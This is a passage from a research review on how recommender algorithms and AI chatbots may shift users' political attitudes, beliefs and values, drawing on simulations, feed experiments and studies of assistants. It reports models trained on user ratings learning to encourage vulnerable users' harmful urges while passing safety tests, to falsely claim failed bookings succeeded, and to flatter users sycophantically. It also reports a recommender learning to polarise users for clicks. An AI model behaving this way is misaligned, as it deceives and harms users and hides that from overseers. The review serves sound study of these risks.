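Only opposing content changes these users. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than one. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. Posts from the user's own side change nothing, and no post changes the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probabilities at 0.75, because a user who clicked on every post from her own side seemed unrealistic to them. (The formula in their appendix puts the cap at 1.)

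A worked example shows why opposing posts can pay. Suppose the factor is always 1.1, a number chosen here for illustration. If the system shows a strong-left user nothing but left-wing posts, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows her seven right-wing posts first, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises to the cap, and it can expect

7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95

clicks. With a factor of 1.02, the right-wing posts would cost more clicks than they gained, and the best policy would be to show her left-wing posts throughout. The break-even factor is about 1.026. The incentive to polarise her therefore depends on how strongly she reacts, as well as on how many steps the system counts.

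Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning. They used its simple form rather than the deep-learning version that large platforms would need, because the simple form provably converges towards the best policy. Each training episode began with one of the five users, picked at random. They then evaluated the trained system over 10,000 episodes with each type of user.

With left-wing users, the system showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of an episode, and the user's responses revealed her type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half, when her views had hardened, it showed mainly left-wing posts. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Nothing the system did could change the centrist user, so it recommended what he already liked. The same three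 phases appeared with kinds of user that were not in its training, including one who started with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing posts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising reaction into their simulation, so their result is not evidence that real people react this way. It does show that a system rewarded for clicks can discover and use such a reaction without being told to polarise anyone. They took the reaction from a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. But the evidence conflicts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites Bail's experiment alongside a 2021 field experiment by Levy in which polarisation fell. If opposing posts soften people's views, the strategy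 the simulated system learned would not work on them.

"Polarise" also has a narrow meaning in this model. A polarised user is one who clicks more often on posts from her own side. The model does not represent her views on policy or her feelings about her opponents, and Kasirzadeh and Evans explicitly use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the system with a crude rule that shows random posts for the first ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has the highest click rate so far. The rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept producing the tampering policy even though a policy that wasn't designed to polarise anyone did about as well. But the result also suggests that the system gained little from tampering. Q-learning can find a small gain in a simulation with little noise, but such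 a gain might be undetectable on a real platform, as the Effective Altruism Forum contributor suspected. The comparison is also imperfect, because the crude rule shows each left-wing or right-wing user about three opposing posts by chance, which hardens her views a little too.

### A recommender rewarded for polarising

An operator could also polarise people on purpose. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by an earlier version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper, simulates this case. Each user's political belief is a number between −1, the far left, and 1, the far right. Posts have positions on the same scale, which Sparr divides into seven categories. The direction in which a post moves a user's belief depends on

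d(1 − d²)

where d is the post's position minus the user's. If they are less than 1 apart, the post draws her towards it, and if they are further apart, it repels her. A user at −0.3 would move left after seeing a post at −0.8, and she would also move left after seeing one at 0.9. Users who keep receiving posts they do not click on become dissatisfied and may leave.

Sparr trained three systems by reinforcement learning and gave each a different reward. He then tested them on the same 1,000 simulated users:

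| Clicks that earn a point | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.60 | 15% |
| Far-left and far-right posts only | 0.59 | 18% |
| Lean-left, centre and lean-right posts only | 0.51 | 23% |

The system that was rewarded only for clicks on extreme posts moved users' beliefs to around −0.8 or 0.8. It began with mild posts from the user's own side and switched to extreme posts once the user was engaged. In this simulation, clicking on posts makes a user easier to influence. This strategy worked least well on users in the centre, nearly half of whom left.

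On average, the system that earned a point for any click recommended no far-left or far-right posts, and fewer users ended up at the extremes. But users gathered around two peaks, one on each side of the centre. Sparr says one could call this an increase in polarisation, because the average distance between users grew.

Both simulations include users whom opposing posts repel, but a system rewarded for clicks learned to exploit this only in Kasirzadeh and Evans's, probably because the two simulations generate clicks differently. In Sparr's, the chance of a click depends on how far the post is from the user's belief. Extremists are no more likely to click on extreme posts than moderates are to click on moderate ones, so the system gains little by turning moderates into extremists. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, users with hardened views click more. Russell's hypothesis can hold only if this is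 also true of real people, at least to some degree.

Sparr's result is weaker evidence in one respect because he used a deep-learning method, which may settle on a harmless policy even when a tampering policy would get more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans had avoided deep learning for this reason. Sparr's system may therefore have missed a way to increase its reward by polarising people. Sparr also says that the thesis does not prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

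### What feeds show people

On real platforms, a feed could affect politics in at least three ways. It could expose people to more partisan or hostile posts, change their attitudes to policy issues such as immigration or the war in Ukraine, or increase affective polarisation, which is dislike of political opponents as people. Exposure is the easiest to measure, but evidence about exposure alone cannot show whether a feed has the other two effects.

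Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied what users saw on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order.

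The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Both differences were a modest 0.24 standard deviations. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

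Earlier research had found that emotional tweets get more engagement, but users might have chosen to follow emotional people. Milli and colleagues separated the algorithm's choices from the user's by comparing the tweets the algorithm selected with a chronological feed from accounts each user already followed. The separation is imperfect because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. The algorithm may therefore have made the chronological feed more divisive over the years too, in which case the comparison understates its effect.

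When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological one overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, so the feed that increased engagement also showed users political tweets they wanted less.

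Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. Still, a feed based on what people say they want to see could be more one-sided than a feed based on what they are predicted to click on.

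### Filter bubbles

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, posts from the other side harden people's views and posts from their own side have no effect. This is nearly the reverse of the usual theory of filter bubbles, which are feeds fitted so closely to a person's existing views that they rarely show any others. In that theory, people engage with posts they agree with, the algorithm shows them more of the same, and their views become more extreme.

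The strongest version of this theory was about YouTube, and held that its recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" to ever more extreme videos. Milli and colleagues point to later studies showing that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. These viewers may already have been looking for such material. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that research on YouTube and Google's search engine has found little evidence of filter bubbles.

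On Facebook, by contrast, posts from like-minded sources were common. Researchers working with the company during the 2020 US election tested whether exposure to these sources affected polarisation and political attitudes, and found no evidence that it did. A one-sided feed therefore need not change its reader's views. If she chose most of its sources because she already agreed with them, the feed may have little left to change.

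Feeds can also be divisive without being one-sided. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that experiments have given mixed results because researchers varied which side people heard from, and that the posts' hostility matters more. A civil argument and an insult from the same opponent both count as exposure to the other side, but they could easily have opposite effects on how a reader feels about that side.

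### Switching the algorithm off and on

The best-known test of a whole feed algorithm took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with the platforms' owner, Meta, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less. But the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation, measured between two weeks and three months after the start, and detected no change in political attitudes.

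Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off would not reveal some of its effects, because changes it had already made to what people believe or whom they follow might remain. They therefore ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, that tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. At the time, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

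Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Those the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and more conservative than those who stayed. On a combined index of attitudes to policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). About a quarter of those moved considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, 5.5 percentage points more than among those who stayed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 points more common.

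Among the other 3,759 people, who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. Affective polarisation and party identification did not change significantly in either group. Gauthier and colleagues describe the estimates for these two outcomes as precise, so a large average effect over seven weeks is unlikely.

To explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects, they looked at what the algorithm shows and whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional news media. Of the people who had moved to it, 11.7 per cent followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from those accounts still appear in a chronological feed, so a user who turns the algorithm off keeps seeing some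 of the political content it introduced.

If this explanation is right, the 2020 Meta experiment could have missed an effect that occurred years before it began. However, the X experiment randomised which feed people used during the study, but not which one they had used before. People who had chosen to leave the default feed may respond to it differently from everyone else, a possibility that Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The effect of switching the algorithm on is credible for those people, but it may not show what happened to the majority when they first used the algorithmic feed.

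Attitudes in this experiment moved in one political direction rather than in opposite directions. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, points out in the same article that people who began as progressives moved relatively little, while conservatives and independents moved further to the right. Such a shift could widen disagreement on policy without making anyone dislike their opponents more.

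Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the change is a by-product of ranking for engagement. In his view, the algorithm promotes whatever political content attracts the most attention, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative. Musk's political aims may also have contributed, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company. Neither explanation requires the algorithm to have learned that conservative users click more.

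### Changing how much hostility people see

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of content in users' feeds, whereas switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. Their experiment appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*; the detailed figures below come from the 2024 preprint. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political.

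A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model. The model scored every political post for eight features that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices, opposition to cooperation between the parties and animosity towards the other party. Posts with four or more features counted as hostile. They made up about a tenth of the average feed before the experiment altered it.

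For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, everyone saw their normal feed. For the remaining seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut exposure by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). Northeastern University reports an average change of 2 points in each direction for the published version.

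Piccardi and colleagues calculate that effects of this size equal at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. This comparison concerns only the size of the change. They took their final measurement the day after the experiment and did not test whether the change lasted. Anger and sadness, which participants reported in short surveys inside the feed, also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts, but no significant difference remained in the final survey. Both intervals for feelings towards the other party extend close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than two degrees.

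This experiment found an effect on affective polarisation, while the experiments on Meta's platforms and on X's whole algorithm found none. The results can all be correct. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts so far down one group's feeds that people saw very few of them, whereas a chronological feed still shows any hostile posts from accounts the user follows. They also excluded people who saw little political content, who would presumably have diluted the effect. Their result shows that the supply of hostile posts can change how partisans feel about each other, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm increased that supply. Neither study measured how much X's own algorithm changes affective polarisation over time.

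The experiment also provides evidence on whether a platform would profit from making its users more hostile. Changing the number of hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reshares. However, the reshare rate was 0.46 per cent among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74 per cent in their control group, and Piccardi and colleagues accept that a larger study might find a difference. In a further analysis, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than other political posts. An algorithm that ranks by engagement could therefore increase hostility by promoting political posts in general, without favouring the hostile ones.

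### What the null results rule out

If feed algorithms caused large increases in hostility within a few weeks, and changing the feed quickly reversed them, the Meta and X experiments should have detected this. Their null results therefore make such effects much less likely. Smaller, slower or less reversible effects are harder to exclude.

The experiments lasted between a week and three months, while many people have used these feeds for more than a decade. An effect too small to measure in seven weeks could become large if it accumulated steadily, or it could level off or fade as people grew used to the feed. A short trial cannot show which of these would happen, and multiplying a weekly effect by the number of weeks in ten years assumes that it accumulates steadily.

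Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. If 5 per cent of users became ten degrees colder towards their opponents and the rest did not change, the average would fall by half a degree. The estimates in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment have a margin of error of about two degrees, so a study of that size would probably miss this change. Opposite changes in different people can also cancel out. Researchers can compare effects between groups they define in advance, and Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences, but this method does not help with a small group that nobody thought to define.

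Even a very large and long trial of this kind would miss effects that spread to everyone, because it compares people within a single society. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and these posts will reach people with chronological feeds and people with no account. The treatment and control groups would then be equally affected, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the Meta experiment. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to compare whole communities or countries with different algorithms, which are hard to assign at random.

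These gaps aren't themselves evidence of harm, because a trial that could have missed an increase in hostility could, for the same reasons, have missed a decrease. For example, feeds might slowly make people more tolerant, or a small group might have become much warmer towards its opponents.

A null result from a trial that cannot detect slow polarisation does not change how likely slow polarisation is relative to no polarisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives equal probability to algorithms causing large and rapid polarisation, slow polarisation, or none. A trial has a 10 per cent chance of a null result in the first case and a 95 per cent chance in each of the others. After one null result, the probability of rapid polarisation falls from 33 to 5 per cent, and the other two probabilities rise to 47.5 per cent each. Anyone who thinks slow polarisation is more likely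 than none therefore needs other evidence.

Two findings together make a gradual effect plausible. Milli and colleagues found that an engagement-based feed shows more hostility, and Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing more hostility makes people colder towards their opponents in the short run. We still lack evidence that these short-run changes last and add up, and the emotional effects had disappeared by the end of the second experiment, which is a reason for doubt.

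### Whether real recommenders tamper with users

None of these field studies shows that a deployed system has learned to polarise its users as a strategy. They randomly assigned people to different feeds or compared the feeds' contents, which can show what a feed contains and how it affects its readers, but not why the system selected those posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm promoted divisive tweets, but we would expect this equally from a system that had learned to polarise people and from one that had only learned which tweets attract attention.

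In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the distinctive sign of tampering was that the system first showed people posts they were unlikely to click on, then recovered the lost clicks after their views had hardened. Milli and colleagues examined each user's feed at a single point in time, so they could not have seen this sequence. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people at the start and end of a seven-week period, but their evidence that the algorithm promotes conservative posts does not show that it gave up engagement at first to gain more later.

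The available evidence on how Twitter ranked tweets at the time also fits better with a side effect. According to Milli and colleagues, in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement with each one, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A ranker of this kind optimises only for the immediate response to each tweet. But Milli and colleagues note that platforms also run experiments to find which ranking algorithms bring users back, and Krueger and colleagues' work suggests that such selection could favour algorithms that change their users.

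A platform could investigate this more directly than outsiders can. It could randomly assign users to a ranker trained only on immediate engagement or to one trained on engagement over several months, then survey both groups' attitudes. If the second group's views hardened more, the platform could check its records for posts that the long-term ranker had recommended despite a low predicted chance of engagement. It would still have to rule out innocent reasons for those recommendations, since recommenders also show people posts they may not like in order to learn their tastes. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension let them rearrange X's feed without the company's permission, but it gave them no access to the training of X's ranking algorithm.

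## Influence by chatbots and AI assistants

A chatbot or AI assistant has more ways to influence a user than a recommender does, because it writes a new reply to what she has just said, while a recommender can only choose among posts that other people have written. If Alice asks her assistant whether one burger a week really matters, it can argue either way, and it can call the burger a treat or a relapse. If it keeps a record of their earlier conversations, it can also bring up what she said when she was ill.

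Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, point out that exchanges with AI assistants affect what information people get, how they frame a question, how they interpret evidence and when they feel ready to act. The exchanges are private, so nobody else is there to object. People often ask to be influenced, with questions such as "what would you do as an expert?" Some of this influence is welcome. Unlike a nudge, an assistant can offer Alice reasons, which she can examine and reject.

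Most experiments with chatbots measure attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable views of particular things, such as a tax or a politician. Attitudes depend on beliefs as well as values, so a chatbot can change a person's attitudes without changing their values.

### Why approval can reward influence

Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of answers, and people judge an answer after they have read it. By then, the answer may have changed the standards or beliefs that they judge it by. If θ₁ is Alice's preference state after reading answer a, her rating is

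R_{θ₁}(a)

and not R_{θ₀}(a), the rating that her initial state would have given it. Suppose she asks about the weekly burger and gets one of two answers. With invented ratings out of ten, the case might look like this:

| Answer | By her standards before reading it | By her standards after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stick to your plan" | 8 | 7 |
| "One burger won't hurt, and you deserve it" | 3 | 9 |

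The developer sees only the right-hand column, so training favours the reassuring answer. A shorter optimisation horizon would not help, because the change in Alice and the reward for it happen within a single step.

Alice need not rate answers by her earlier standards. She can only rate an answer after reading it, and a good explanation also earns a high rating by changing her mind. If the assistant correctly tells her that her doctor's latest results show a weekly burger is safe for her, her rating should go up. But a rating of 9 doesn't show whether the answer informed her or merely persuaded her.

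Carroll and colleagues argue that many variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback most resemble objectives that reward questionable influence. The best-known symptom is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can influence users even though the model follows their views instead of leading them. If a user was wavering and the assistant's agreement settles the matter, the user's preferences have developed differently than they would have without it.

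The source of the approval used in training also matters. Companies have mostly paid annotators to rate answers, but they can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that user ratings are riskier because a user reveals a lot about herself in the conversation, so the model can learn tricks that work on people like her. A model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators can still be misled, however. The paper cites a user study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

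### Learning to target vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a language model on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards answers with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down. They used four settings, in which conversations lasted one or two turns.

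In the therapy setting, users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them. In the political setting, it learned to agree with users however extreme their opinions were.

In the booking setting, the model had a faulty tool for buying tickets. Users could not see the tool fail, and they gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

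In the advice setting, simulated users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying cigarettes for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could improve their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This setting comes closest to the influence Russell describes, because the model changed what users did. In the therapy setting, users already had the urge and the model only had to approve of it. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic.

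Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. A minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and gave harmful encouragement good ratings. The others were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the groups differed in other ways, so the model did not need an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

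Targeting gets the model the most approval here because the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable approve of being encouraged and the other 98 per cent do not. Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. A tester who picked 50 conversations at random would expect to see only one vulnerable user. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored about the same as it had before training.

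The researchers' remedies worked only partly. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety-training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model then stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

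These results show what a model can learn if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so or whether the answers would change those users. The experiments were also too short to measure gradual influence. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

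### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' ratings. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

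The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explains that it had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

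OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent the sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but users in randomised comparisons preferred it, which persuaded the company to release it. Such comparisons have the same weakness as the ratings used in training. If people like to hear that they are right, the more sycophantic version will win. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it gave too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their use of ChatGPT changes over time.

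The episode confirms that training on approval can produce sycophancy in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. However, the evidence for the cause is OpenAI's own account, and the company made several changes at once. The account gives no indication that the model had learned to change its users so that they would rate it better later, and OpenAI reported no measurements of how users' beliefs or values changed.

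### Persuasion by AI and by people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far a conversation with an AI can change people. They ran four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with either a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the stance again. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

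The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. Several leading AI models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, argued for the same stances.

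| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last figure compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment, and the others pool several experiments. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but it made no significant difference to how persuasive they were. Of the participants who initially opposed a stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

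The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far attitudes moved.

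This is partly reassuring, because the AI persuaded people by giving them information, which is how most of us would want to change our minds. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. An attitude formed this way may rest on false beliefs, and the person who holds it probably won't notice.

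The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

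When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, most of the persuasion had worn off. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on their donations.

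A single 15-minute conversation had a large effect on attitudes that day and a small one months later. It is a little surprising that any effect lasted, given everything else the participants must have read and heard in the meantime. The researchers had preregistered the experiments but not the follow-up, though they checked that the AI's lead in attitudes did not depend on which participants returned.

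These experiments measured how well an AI can persuade when someone tells it to, but an assistant that answers Alice's questions about food has no such instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade, as evidence that ordinary exchanges can shift political views too. They also cite experiments in which conversations with AI led people to give up conspiracy theories, adopt them, or change their position on a moral question. The conspiracy experiments measured beliefs, while a position on a moral question is closer to a value, though someone can change her view of one case without changing the principle she applied to it.

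### Conversations with Claude

Experiments assign people a topic and a persuader, whereas in ordinary use people bring their own problems and decide how much to rely on the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns instead of reading the conversations themselves.

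The ratings covered three ways a conversation might leave someone less in charge of her own life. The assistant could distort her picture of reality, for instance by agreeing that her family is spying on her. She could also let it make her value judgements, for instance by asking it to decide who is right in a quarrel, or let it direct her actions, for instance by sending her partner a message it wrote. Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential" because they rated the risk in a conversation and usually could not see what happened afterwards.

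Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In a severe case involving value judgements, the user systematically hands them over to the assistant, for example by telling it that she trusts only its ethical guidance. Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

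Users mostly asked for Claude's judgement, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", rather than resisting pressure from it. Claude answered, called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and wrote messages for users to send. Sycophancy was the most common cause of a distorted picture of reality. Claude confirmed users' suspicions and they built on the confirmation, so the story usually grew during the conversation. Conversations about value judgements were steadier, and users repeatedly asked for verdicts on the same situation.

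The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, and found that users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in this sample of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own.

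That last result is weak evidence, as Sharma and colleagues stress. Their method detects a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. It can identify people who act against their values, but it would miss almost everyone who has acquired new ones, because they would see nothing to complain about. In the harder version of the Alice example, she ends up sincerely content with eating badly, so her conversations would contain no regret for the classifier to find.

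It also has no comparison group. People asked friends to take their side in quarrels before chatbots existed, and some of those who asked Claude would have reached the same view of their partner without it.

The ratings are approximate. When the researchers compared them with human judgements, over 95 per cent were within one level of severity, but this is a lenient standard for a scale with only four levels, from "none" to "severe". The study's two lead authors also work for Anthropic, which makes the assistant and the models that rated it. Anthropic has an interest in low numbers, though it did not have to publish the patterns that Sharma and colleagues describe.

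### How users rate these conversations

A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate is more directly relevant to training. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. (The classifiers did flag some cases of adopted judgements in this sample.) But the share was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief.

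We would expect this pattern if people rate answers by the beliefs they formed from them. A developer who trained on these ratings would penalise messages that users regret, but would reward delusions that users don't regret. However, the comparison is between different conversations rather than different answers to the same question, and people who ask for emotional support may simply give higher ratings than people who ask for help with broken code. Sharma and colleagues report the same pattern within each type of topic, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

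They then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger batches. If the reward model had favoured disempowering answers, they would have become more common as the batches grew, but their frequency changed little. So the reward model neither passed on the bias in users' ratings nor corrected it.

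In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. They may also have had fewer technical failures to complain about as the models improved, which would leave a larger share of personal conversations in the sample. The data are not enough to separate these explanations.

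### What might happen over months of use

Several researchers expect the largest effects to come from long use. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose a theoretical framework in which small adjustments by the user and the assistant add up. A user's existing beliefs shape the questions she asks. She trusts the answers and leaves some of the thinking to the assistant, which adapts to what she seems to want. Her next questions start from the last answers, so she considers fewer alternatives and grows more confident without having learned anything new.

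They call the result cognitive and behavioural drift. It is broader than value drift because it includes changes in beliefs, in what people accept as evidence and in how often they check an answer. They also suggest that it can spread to people who never use a chatbot, for example when one family member's confident claims lower the standard of proof for the whole household. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a formal model by Chandra and others that gives the idea of drift some support, though this too is a simulation. In the model, even an idealised user who updates her beliefs rationally can gradually come to believe something false through her exchanges with a chatbot.

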